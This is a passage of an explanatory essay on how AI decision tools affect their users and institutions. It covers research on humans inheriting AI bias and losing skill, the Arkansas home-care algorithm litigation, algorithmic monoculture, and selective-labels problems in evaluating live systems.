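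Employers often rely on human review as a safeguard when they use AI hiring tools. In a survey that HRD cites, 80% of organisations with such tools said they reject nobody without human review. But in a Brookings commentary, *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, the researchers conclude that people cannot adequately spot and correct the tools' bias, and that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short. They also think bias tests in recruiters' training may help, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), but one of them, Aylin Caliskan, doesn't want to leave all the responsibility with users.

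Reasonable people can differ on the judgements recruiters make, but Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used a task with a clear right answer. They invented a disease so that nobody would have prior knowledge of it, and showed 169 psychology students squares of 2,500 dark and light cells that stood for tissue samples. Students had to diagnose the disease whenever dark cells outnumbered light ones (or the reverse, for half of the students). Each student judged 60 samples, and about half of the students also saw an AI's diagnosis of each sample. The AI's diagnosis was right for 50 samples and wrong for the ten that were 40% dark.

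Students without the AI misjudged an average of 0.69 of those ten samples, and students with it misjudged 2.21. Neither group made many mistakes on the other 50. Results varied widely within the AI group. The standard deviation was 3.17, which is only possible if some students accepted the wrong label on more than half of the ten samples. Students who made more of these errors also rated the AI as more accurate and more helpful. Trust may have made them careless, but a student who never noticed the AI's mistakes would also naturally rate it highly.

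### Errors that outlast the advice

Vicente and Matute then tested whether the errors persisted without the AI. In their second experiment, 199 people recruited online judged 60 samples with or without the AI, and then everyone judged 25 samples without it. In the third, 197 people each judged 40 samples with the AI and 40 without, in one order or the other. The researchers told them clearly whether the AI was on or off.

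| Experiment | Order | Errors on 40%-dark samples, first phase | Errors on 40%-dark samples, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| 2 | No AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| 3 | AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| 3 | No AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In the second experiment, people's error rate halved when they stopped having the AI, but it was still more than three times as high as among people who had never had it. In the third experiment, the error rate hardly fell.

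The third experiment also tested whether practice protects people from the AI's errors. Participants who began without the AI learned to judge these samples almost perfectly, but then made as many errors with the AI as people who had started with it. About 81% of all participants in the experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes. An office therefore can't assume that its staff will resist a system's errors, even if it trains them on manual work first and warns them that the system is fallible.

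The errors may have persisted because participants needed time to start looking carefully again, or because they had learned a new rule from the labels. Vicente and Matute find some support for learning, since the bias spread to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled. In the third experiment, people who had already worked with the AI put 3.72 of the five equal samples in the category that its error favoured. People who had not yet seen the AI put 2.65 there, close to the 2.5 that guessing would give. The unaided phase directly followed the aided one, so the experiments don't show whether the effect would have lasted until the next day, although Vicente and Matute write of a long-term influence.

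### How a small bias grows

The researchers invented the AI's error in these experiments, but Glickman and Sharot (2024) started with a human error in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on new sets. The network classified 65% of the new sets as more sad, although again only half of them were.

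The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy, with only 63% of them correct. When a picture is little help in predicting its label, the best guess is whichever label is more common, so a slight majority in the data can become a large one in the predictions. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the network on artificial labels. When they took accurate labels and switched 3% of them to "sad", the network's bias was also 3 percentage points. When the labels were random and 53% of them were "sad", it classified every set as sad. A network trained on the noisy decisions of a real office might exaggerate a small preference in the same way.

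Another 50 people then worked with the biased network. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. Before working with the network, they had called 49.9% of the sets sad. While working with it, they called an average of 56.3% sad in their first answers, rising from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. Their own judgement had shifted and they weren't just copying the network, because they gave these answers before seeing its response to the same faces.

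When people took the network's place in the chain, the bias did not grow. A second group of people studied the first group's answers and then called 54.8% of new sets sad, about as many as the first group. A third group saw the second group's answers, and its share of "sad" answers barely changed, from 50.6% to 51.5%. The network was more influential partly because it was more biased and partly because people believed it was an AI. When Glickman and Sharot presented the network as another person, "sad" answers reached only 55.3% in the last block. The share reached 54.6% when they presented human answers as an AI's, although human answers labeled as human had little effect.

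People can also learn to be more accurate from an AI. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. An algorithm that overstated this by about 25 percentage points raised their own estimates by about 2 points, while an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Relative to how people had done on their own, the two effects were about the same size. Yet people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, so they underestimated the biased one's influence.

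Glickman and Sharot obtained a similar result with a commercial product. When they asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. They showed 100 people six faces, one of them a white man's, and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. People chose the white man 32% of the time before they looked at the generated pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns instead of the pictures showed no such increase.

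The experiments cover only one turn of the feedback loop, because Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the network on the answers of the people it had influenced. They also did not test how long the influence lasted.

### Do professionals behave in the same way?

In experiments with students and invented tasks, researchers can be confident that the advice caused the errors, because they assign it at random and know the right answer. They cannot tell from these experiments how often a doctor or a benefits inspector would make the same errors. Professionals know their subject and have to answer for their decisions, which should make them harder to mislead. But they may work with a system for years, under time pressure, and on cases where the mistake is much less obvious than a miscounted colour.

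*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which university admissions officers deferred little to a model's scores. A selective American university showed its officers a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy, one from one year of past decisions and the other from two. The models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants, typically one or two points apart. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers saw.

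Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, the chance of admission rose by 0.42 percentage points when officers saw the higher score, a difference that could easily be chance. The officers did not follow the score mechanically, but the result does not rule out a meaningful influence. The confidence interval excludes only effects larger than about one percentage point, and since only about 4% of these applicants got in, one extra point would improve an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter.

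Both models had also learned from the same university's past decisions. If those decisions were biased, both scores could reproduce the bias, and officers who followed either score would reproduce it too. The experiment tested whether arbitrary differences between two models affect admissions, so it would not detect an old bias that both models shared.

Lee and colleagues point out that the university used the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention. The score had no cut-off, and experienced officers read the essays and references themselves. They may have ignored the score or given little weight to small differences in it, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Either way, the officers had much more information than a recommendation, and their employer expected them to use that information.

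In other field studies that Lee and colleagues review, the outcome depended heavily on the people and the institution. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used their own judgement alongside an algorithm to decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse to investigate, and they reduced the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children from 20% to 9%. In Kentucky, by contrast, a bail reform gave judges a default recommendation based on a risk score, and they overrode it in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores, but were lenient with young defendants and used the scores less over time. Human discretion can therefore correct a system's bias or add a new one, and an office would have to measure its own decisions to find out which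 it is doing.

### Losing the skill to work without AI

The evidence on deskilling comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the screen as a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, comparing colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Fortune (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, found the result surprising and suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible.

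The fall could be misleading if doctors had saved a particular kind of patient for unaided work. This seems unlikely because, according to Reiss in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, the centres allocated colonoscopies at random once they had AI. But the season, the patients or something else at the centres may have changed between the first period and the second, and random allocation in the second period doesn't correct for that.

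A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
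|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Adjusted for differences between patients, the results for neither group were clearly better or worse after the period with the AI than before it.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did their unaided procedures, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once people stop using AI. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to rely on it, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the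 Polish study.

Learning with AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on their own, but the study had only six doctors. Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection after AI was introduced, which the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* presents as encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious about that study because it lasted three years, and doctors may improve with practice over that time anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

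### Separating habituation from skill loss

These disagreements are partly about what to compare. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines separate effects for getting used to an AI and for losing it. For example, researchers could check the decisions of four groups of doctors in the sixth month of a trial.

| Access to AI | Correct decisions in month six |
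|---|---|
| Never | 70% |
| For the first time in month six | 80% |
| Every month | 74% |
| Every month until month six, then none | 66% |

The immediate effect is the gain for someone who has just received the AI, here 10 percentage points. The habituation effect is the difference between long-standing users and new ones, here a loss of 6 points. Together they give an overall gain of 4 points, and a trial comparing permanent users with people who never had the AI would measure only this total. The skilling effect is the difference between people who have just lost the AI and people who never had it, here a loss of 4 points. These doctors have therefore lost skill, even though the AI still improves their work.

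A hospital would respond differently to each result. If the habituation effect is negative, the hospital still needs to attend to the AI while it's in use, for instance by regularly retraining its users. It might also need to interview them to find the cause, because performance can fall when people trust the AI too much or when they get annoyed with its alerts and ignore them. If the skilling effect is negative, the hospital has a problem when the AI breaks down or has to be withdrawn.

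Many trials randomise case by case, so the same doctor sees the AI's advice for some patients and not for others. This design doesn't work if experience with the AI changes how the doctor treats the other patients. Wang and Baiocchi instead propose assigning some people to have the AI throughout, some never to have it, and others to gain or lose it at staggered times. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed dealt with repeated exposure.

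Vicente and Matute's second experiment included a group that never had the AI, which is the comparison needed to show an effect on skill. The Polish and Norwegian studies had no group of doctors who worked without AI over the same months, so neither can fully separate the effect of AI from other changes over time.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Inherited bias could also spread through a population if many people consult the same language model and its developers train the next version on what those people write. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop will eventually lead people to agree on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change. They call this state lock-in, but they are describing confidence in a belief rather than how hard it is to change a system.

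In one mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy observations and tells a language model what they believe. The language model combines these beliefs into an answer that everyone receives. People treat this answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. They then give the language model their new, more confident beliefs.

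Let *N* be the number of participants, including the language model, λ₁ the weight that the model gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the model's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's evidence at face value. The group locks in when

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the product is 4. A piece of evidence that one person gives the model counts four times as much when it returns to the group, then sixteen times as much, and so on. New observations arrive only at a steady rate, so they soon hardly matter. With both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25, so the evidence counts for less each time it returns, and the group eventually finds the truth.

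Above the threshold, the process is path dependent because errors in the earliest observations determine what everyone ends up believing. The theorem shows that the group will almost certainly not settle on the exact truth, but it doesn't give the size of the error, which could be tiny if the early observations were good. The model also assumes that people never realise they are hearing their own opinions. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and abilities that language models acquire without learning from people, could work against lock-in.

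They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on American politics and population decline. Each repeatedly consulted another copy, which it treated as an expert but which only summarised the group's opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. This is weak evidence about people, since the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the expert and gave them no new facts that might have changed their opinions.

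Qiu and colleagues take their real-world evidence from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They arranged the concepts in these conversations in a tree, with related ones on nearby branches. They counted users' messages as diverse if two concepts chosen at random from them tended to be far apart in the tree. They focused on concepts about morality, politics or religion.

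Over the year, this diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The better evidence for the hypothesis comes from three dates when the site replaced a model with a newer version. Each time, the trend in diversity bent downwards on the main measure. Other influences usually change gradually, so a sudden bend suggests that the new version contributed to it.

Qiu and colleagues found that diversity fell on all six measures after updates, but the fall was statistically significant on only two, and the main measure was not one of them. This doesn't show that a feedback loop caused the fall. A new version may write differently, or be better at certain tasks and so attract different requests, whether or not it has learned from earlier users' opinions. Qiu and colleagues tried to account for changes in who was using the site by following the most active 1% of users, but they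 say they don't know why diversity fell.

Even a real fall in diversity would not by itself show lock-in. People may ask a chatbot about fewer moral or political subjects without changing their opinions on any of them, and WildChat does not record whether their beliefs became less accurate or harder to change. A proper test would randomly assign people to different chatbots and then measure their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to run one, but outside researchers could also use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

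## Why do institutions find it hard to stop using a system?

An organisation can keep depending on a system that none of its staff trust. Suppose managers at the imaginary benefits office discover that the fraud score is too high for lodgers and want to stop using it. The provider could switch it off in a minute, but the office would then need another way to choose which of its 20,000 claimants to inspect. After a few years of using the score, it may no longer have one.

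### What an office builds around a score

The most obvious obstacle is staff. When the office adopted the score, it let half of its file reviewers go and trained the others to work from a ranked list. To go back, it would have to recruit new reviewers and retrain the old ones, some of whom may have lost skill. Other agencies never had enough people to do the work without AI, so they have no former staff to call back. For example, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), American states are giving AI some of the extra work that stricter rules for health and food benefits will create in 2027.

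Over time, institutions also build their procedures and budgets around the score. An office's manual may tell inspectors to visit everyone who scores above 70, and its budget may pay for 1,000 visits but no staff to decide whom to visit. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, imagine an AI that recommends how to divide up work. In one arrangement, a manager decides whether to adopt each recommendation. In another, the same software's recommendations are default assignments and employees have to justify overriding them, so disagreeing with the software takes more effort than agreeing.

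Other software may use the score too. Suppose the payment system delays payments to anyone who scores above 70. If the old model put 5% of claimants above 70 and its replacement puts 2% there, delays will fall by more than half, even though nobody decided to reduce them. The office has to find every program that uses the score before it can safely replace the model.

Contracts can tie an office to one supplier for decades. Since 2006, the consulting firm Deloitte has run Michigan's system for deciding who qualifies for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Its contracts are worth roughly $768 million, according to WNYC's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*. A rival would probably have to reproduce twenty years of rules and corrections that Deloitte's staff already know, though the arrangement may have lasted only because the state is content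 with it.

Secrecy makes it harder to judge whether a replacement would be better. Around 2011, Idaho introduced a formula to set home-care budgets for severely disabled people, and some budgets fell by as much as 42%. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) reports that the state had built the tool itself but refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. The officials who heard appeals felt they lacked both the authority and the expertise to question a result. Eppink (2023), a lawyer for the claimants, told the US Senate that they eventually found the formulas in hidden spreadsheet cells, and that staff had brainstormed one of the two questionnaires used as inputs and never validated it.

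Admitting an error to one claimant can also invite claims from everyone else the error affected. An office can limit this risk by correcting individual cases and leaving the software unchanged. Tech Policy Press's *Automation and the Fight for Care* points out that when someone wins an appeal over home care, the algorithm stays the same and the next person has to appeal too.

A system may be hard to correct because the deployer has to answer claimants' complaints but cannot change the code, while the provider, who can, seldom meets the claimants. Gules-Guctas, in *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, examined 71 American court dockets and traced unlawful results to faults in translating legal requirements into code. Checking that translation requires knowledge of both the law, which the deploying agency has, and the program, which the provider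 has, so neither can easily do it alone.

### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas ran into some of these obstacles in a case that involved no machine learning. The main ones were rules written around a tool, a fear of claims, and a split between vendor and agency. Medicaid there pays for carers who help elderly and disabled people wash, dress and eat at home. Until 2016, a state nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of help they needed. From 2013, the nurse used an electronic questionnaire with more than 280 questions, but still set the hours.

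In January 2016, the state's Department of Human Services merged two home-care programmes into one, called ARChoices, and began to set each person's hours of care with a tool called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs. RUGs was a long, rule-based flowchart that health researchers had written. It used about 60 of the answers to put each person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. The department chose those numbers itself and later admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind them, according to *ARChoices*, a handout by Legal Aid of Arkansas, the law firm that represented the claimants. RUGs did not learn from its results, so any dependence on it came from the organisation that used it.

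A department review in May 2016 found that 47% of participants, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. Lecher reports that some people could lose dozens of hours a month if they scored three instead of four on one question. One assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee.

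Officials could not explain the cuts because nobody in the department knew how the whole process worked. The nurses only entered the answers. The director of the responsible division and senior staff testified that they didn't understand the algorithm and knew of no colleague who could explain it. Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who had developed this family of tools, understood the flowchart, but a software vendor, the Center for Information Management, had written the program based on it.

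Only a court hearing brought their knowledge together. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016) recounts that Ethel Jacobs, a bedridden 90-year-old with advanced dementia, had lost 11 of her 46 weekly hours. Her lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked Fries to work out her group by hand. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, a separate error that gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few.

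Fries later estimated that leaving out diabetes had hurt about 19% of beneficiaries. He did not consider the omission an error, since New York used the same version, and he called the choice between versions marginal. The vendor's president accepted blame only for the cerebral palsy mistake. Ordinary appeals had done little to expose either problem. Of 196 people who appealed in one period, nine won, mostly on procedural grounds. A claimant can dispute a nurse's answer at a hearing, but has little chance of finding a fault in code that the department doesn't understand.

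The discovery also raised the question of compensation. In emails that Lecher describes, officials suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to object. De Liban asked how anyone could have appealed over a fault the department had not noticed. One official eventually wrote that compensating people felt like the right thing to do.

### What Arkansas had to rebuild

The lawsuits mostly challenged how the state had introduced and explained RUGs. Faults there were easier to prove than faults in how the tool allocated care. In November 2016, a federal court ruled for Jacobs because the department's letters did not properly explain the cuts, but it rejected her claim about the standards behind the cuts, according to Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016). The department rewrote the letters and kept using the algorithm. Dobbs got her hours back, lost them again,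 and regained them during an appeal.

Seven other claimants sued in state court in January 2017, alleging an average cut of 43%. In May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen found that the department had not given the public adequate notice of the change and barred it from using RUGs for anyone until it had properly adopted the rule.

Legal Aid said that nurses could go back to setting the hours. But the federal government paid about 70% of the programme's costs, and it had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that when the state asked, a federal official replied that nurses could not use their discretion and that his agency would not approve such a method. De Liban objected that the state's letter was slanted and that federal regulations did not require an algorithm. The department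 maintained that it had no lawful way to assess people. From June to October, the number of waiting applications rose from 870 to almost 2,400, and the number of participants overdue for their annual assessment rose from 1,360 to more than 2,800.

The department first tried an emergency rule, but Griffen suspended it and held the department in contempt. The state's Supreme Court later overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two. Meanwhile, the department collected public comments, held five hearings and adopted a permanent rule. Griffen lifted the ban on 8 October 2018, and RUGs was lawfully back in use. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), a study of 40 contested systems, omits this stage from its short account.

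In January 2019, the department replaced RUGs with another assessment tool, ARIA. Nurses employed by Optum ask the questions, and an algorithm sorts people into tiers. De Liban told The Markup, in *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020), that about 30% of people who had previously qualified lost their eligibility. Arkansas therefore gave up one algorithm within three years, but it did not go back to letting nurses decide. Federal policy may explain this just as well as the state's earlier choice. If the federal agency would also have refused to approve nurses' discretion in 2016, Arkansas would have ended up with an algorithm regardless of which one it started with.

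The best-known payment in the case concerned the new tool, ARIA. In 2019, after ARIA assessments, the department ended Ginger Elder's care and cut the care of Benjamin Taylor and Jacquelyn Dearmore by roughly 30%. All three appealed in time, which entitled them to keep their existing hours until a hearing, but they lost those hours for two or three months anyway. They alleged in their complaint, summarised in the Eighth Circuit's *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), that the department's computers made cuts automatically within ten days of a notice. The department conceded making the cuts and called them mistakes. Legal Aid had warned it about the same failure at least 18 times between 2016 and 2019.

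States are largely immune from paying damages in federal court, so the three claimants sued officials personally, and in 2022 the appeals court refused to dismiss the case. The department then settled for $460,000. Each claimant received $120,000, and the other $100,000 went towards legal costs (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care*, 2023). The money was for care withheld during appeals, not for the hours that RUGs had removed from thousands of people. The department also agreed to rebuild its appeals process by rewriting its notices, training its staff, and automatically continuing benefits for anyone who appealed in time and did not opt out.

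### When everyone stops checking

An office may also keep relying on a system because everyone it works with does. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* models this as a game in which users of AI either rework an answer until they understand it, audit it before they use it, or accept it by default. Users change their habits according to how much they trust the AI, how many errors they notice and how tiring they find checking. Those who value quantity and trust fluent answers tend to end up accepting answers by default.

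In the simplest version, two users each choose whether to check the AI's work or delegate to it. One user's payoffs might look like this.

| This user | Other user checks | Other user delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 3 | 1 |
| Delegates | 4 | 2 |

Each user gets one point more by delegating, whatever the other does. Both therefore delegate and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if both checked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Two caseworkers who rely on each other's reports could be in this position, since each saves time by not checking their own report but suffers from errors in the other's.

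The model assumes rather than proves that quality eventually falls as more people delegate. Its players are individual users, so applying it to an institution means assuming that the institution weighs benefits and drawbacks as a person would.

A prisoner's dilemma is also not path dependent, because both users end up delegating wherever they start. The starting point can matter if the model includes a gain from working as others do. Suppose 100 officials share case files. An official who checks produces work of quality 10 for two units of effort, which is worth 5. An official who delegates spends one unit, but the quality of the work is 10 minus 0.08 for every official who delegates. Each official also gains 0.1 for every official who works the same way.

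If all 100 officials check, each gets 15, and anyone who starts to delegate gets only about 10. If all 100 delegate, quality falls from 10 to 2 and each gets 12, but an official who goes back to checking gets only about 5. In both cases, no official gains by switching alone. The office shifts from checking to delegation once about 42 officials delegate.

How a manager can restore checking depends on which situation applies. Where the starting point matters, the manager could move everybody back to checking at the same time, and they would have no reason to drift away again. In the prisoner's dilemma, they would drift unless the manager changed the payoffs permanently. A penalty of 2 points for unchecked work would be enough in the table, because delegating would then earn 2 or 0 points while checking earned 3 or 1. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* also predicts that institutional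 rules would help, and suggests that a minority of users who insist on checking could prevent full delegation. But rules can also discourage checking, as when an office makes its staff justify every departure from the AI's recommendation.

### When many institutions share a model

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model with the same threshold, they all reject the same 10%. Qualified people who apply to all ten get one wrong rejection on average in both cases, but sharing a model concentrates those rejections on a tenth of them, who are rejected by all ten employers.

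Sharing a model also removes a way of discovering mistakes. When lenders use different models, a person wrongly refused by one can borrow from another, and their repayments eventually reveal the mistake. If every lender refuses that person, there are no repayments to reveal it. An institution that wants to leave may also find no other institution with a working alternative to copy. But if the provider does correct the model, every institution using it benefits at once.

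Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that an organisation can have good reason to adopt a shared model even when everyone would do better with separate judgements. In a small example, two firms each hire one of three applicants, one of whom is excellent, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. A human reviewer ranks the excellent applicant first 50% of the time, second 30% of the time and last 20% of the time. The software is slightly better, with 55%, 25% and 20%. Reviewers at the two firms make independent errors, but the software gives both firms the same ranking.

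| One firm's method | Its chance of hiring the excellent applicant if its rival uses a reviewer | Its chance if its rival uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Software | 44.4% | 40.0% |

Each firm does better with the software, whatever the other firm does. Yet when both adopt it, each firm's chance of hiring the excellent applicant falls from 41.3% to 40%, and the chance that either of them does so falls from 82.5% to 80%. This is because the second firm repeats the first firm's mistake when they share software, whereas separate reviewers often spot someone the first firm overlooked.

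*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) compared how often real models all fail the same person with how often this would happen if their errors were independent. For example, if three models each fail 10% of people, independent errors would lead all three to fail the same person 0.1% of the time, so an observed rate of 2% would be twenty times the expected rate. Models trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, and depended on the method of adaptation.

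In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups and colleagues (2023) examined commercial services that process images, speech and text. All the services failed on some of the same inputs, and improvements to one service rarely helped with those inputs. Switching providers may therefore protect people less than it seems to.

Language models have the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if each had picked at random from three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. These studies show that errors overlap on test data, but they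 do not follow real applicants from one employer to the next.

Human recruiters share prejudices too, so the figure of one in ten billion is unrealistically favourable to them. A shared model also doesn't hurt every applicant. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) models a large job market. In that market, employers generally chose less suitable people when they shared an algorithm, but more applicants got their first choice of employer, because anyone whom one employer wanted was attractive to the others as well. Sharing an algorithm also reduced the advantage of people who could send more applications.

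### Reasons to keep a system

An institution may keep a system because it works or because the alternatives are worse, so continued use is weak evidence that the institution is trapped. Arkansas officials argued that nurses' discretion had left room for favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Claimants replied that there was little evidence of this. Officials also said that many people had gained hours under RUGs, but the state never produced figures for the size of the gains or losses. Fries defended the algorithm as a research-based way to divide limited care, and said officials had ignored his advice to protect existing claimants or change their hours gradually.

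Some of the harm also came from the number of hours of care the state chose to provide, a decision it would have had to make with any tool. RUGs determined only how much care one group received relative to another. De Liban thought the state gave people too little help overall, and a different algorithm with the same budget would still have left many people short of care.

High switching costs don't show that an institution is locked in to a worse system either. Suppose errors in a benefits office's present system cost $100,000 a year, and replacing it would cost $150,000. If an alternative's errors would cost $80,000 a year, switching would save $100,000 over five years, so over that period it is cheaper to keep the worse system. If the alternative's errors would cost $120,000 a year, the office should also stay, because it already has the better system. The switching cost is the same in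 both cases, but the office is locked in only in the first.

The calculation also depends on whose losses the office counts. Suppose that in the first case switching would cost only $60,000, and that claimants bear half the cost of the errors. Switching would still save $100,000 over five years, but only $50,000 of that would go to the office. If the office counted only its own losses, it would keep the worse system because switching would cost it more than it saved.

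To find out whether a system is worth keeping, an office has to compare it with an alternative on the same cases. This would have been unusually easy for Arkansas in 2016, because its nurses were already visiting claimants and filling in the questionnaire. For a few months, the department could have asked the nurses to write down how many hours of care they would have given, before the algorithm produced its own figure. Independent reviewers could then have examined the cases where the two figures differed most. The comparison might have exposed the cerebral palsy error before anyone lost care, and would also have tested the state's claim that the nurses' decisions were arbitrary.

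## Why can performance figures from a live system mislead?

Arkansas could have compared its algorithm with its nurses before the algorithm set anyone's care hours. Such comparisons get harder once a system is in use, because people act on its outputs. Their actions determine which outcomes the organisation can record, and sometimes change those outcomes. An organisation that calculates error rates from its own records may therefore conclude that a good model is faulty or fail to notice that a model is harmful.

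### Missing outcomes

A lender cannot learn whether an applicant would repay a loan unless it makes the loan. Its records contain no outcomes for the people it refused, who are the ones it considered the worst risks. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their example was bail, where a court cannot learn whether a defendant would return for trial unless a judge releases them.

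Suppose the imaginary lender that scored 100 applicants had lent only to the 80 who scored below 50%. It would have seen 17 defaults and 63 repayments, but it would not have known whether the other 20 applicants would have repaid. If all 20 would have defaulted, the score missed 17 of 37 defaulters, a false negative rate of 46%. If none would have, it missed all 17 defaulters, a rate of 100%. The true rate was 57%, but the lender's records would be consistent with the whole range. AUC among the 80 borrowers would be 0.71 instead of 0.77, because the lender had turned away the people whom the score separated most clearly from the rest.

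The gap also affects a lender that wants to test a new model on old records. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans and wondered whether machine learning could improve on its loan officers. The company could check the model's decision when it rejected someone the officers had approved, because the records showed whether that borrower had defaulted, but not when it approved someone the officers had refused, because no loan had been made. If the model would accept 5 of every 100 applicants whom the officers refused, it could make anywhere from five more mistakes than the officers on those people to five fewer, and the records can't narrow that range.

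A lender can approve some applications at random to learn how the people it normally refuses would repay. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, did this with 1,967 applications. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used the results to check the usual methods. Among borrowers Monedo had accepted in the normal way, 39% fell at least three months behind, compared with 66% in the random sample. Monedo had historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants, so if the sample was representative, between 16% and 27% of the people it refused would have repaid. Estimates of the model's AUC from accepted borrowers alone were typically off by 0.12, which is a large error.

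Medicine has the same problem when a diagnosis requires an expensive test. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) describes models that look for structural heart disease in electrocardiograms, which are cheap and common. Only an echocardiogram, which costs about twenty times as much, can confirm the disease, so the models have labels only for patients whose doctors already had a reason to order an echocardiogram. Suppose a model catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. If 30% of the patients with echocardiograms have the disease, 77% of the model's alerts will be right. If the hospital then runs the model on everyone who gets an electrocardiogram, and 5% of them have the disease, only 30% of the alerts will be right.

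### What can be inferred about the people a lender refused

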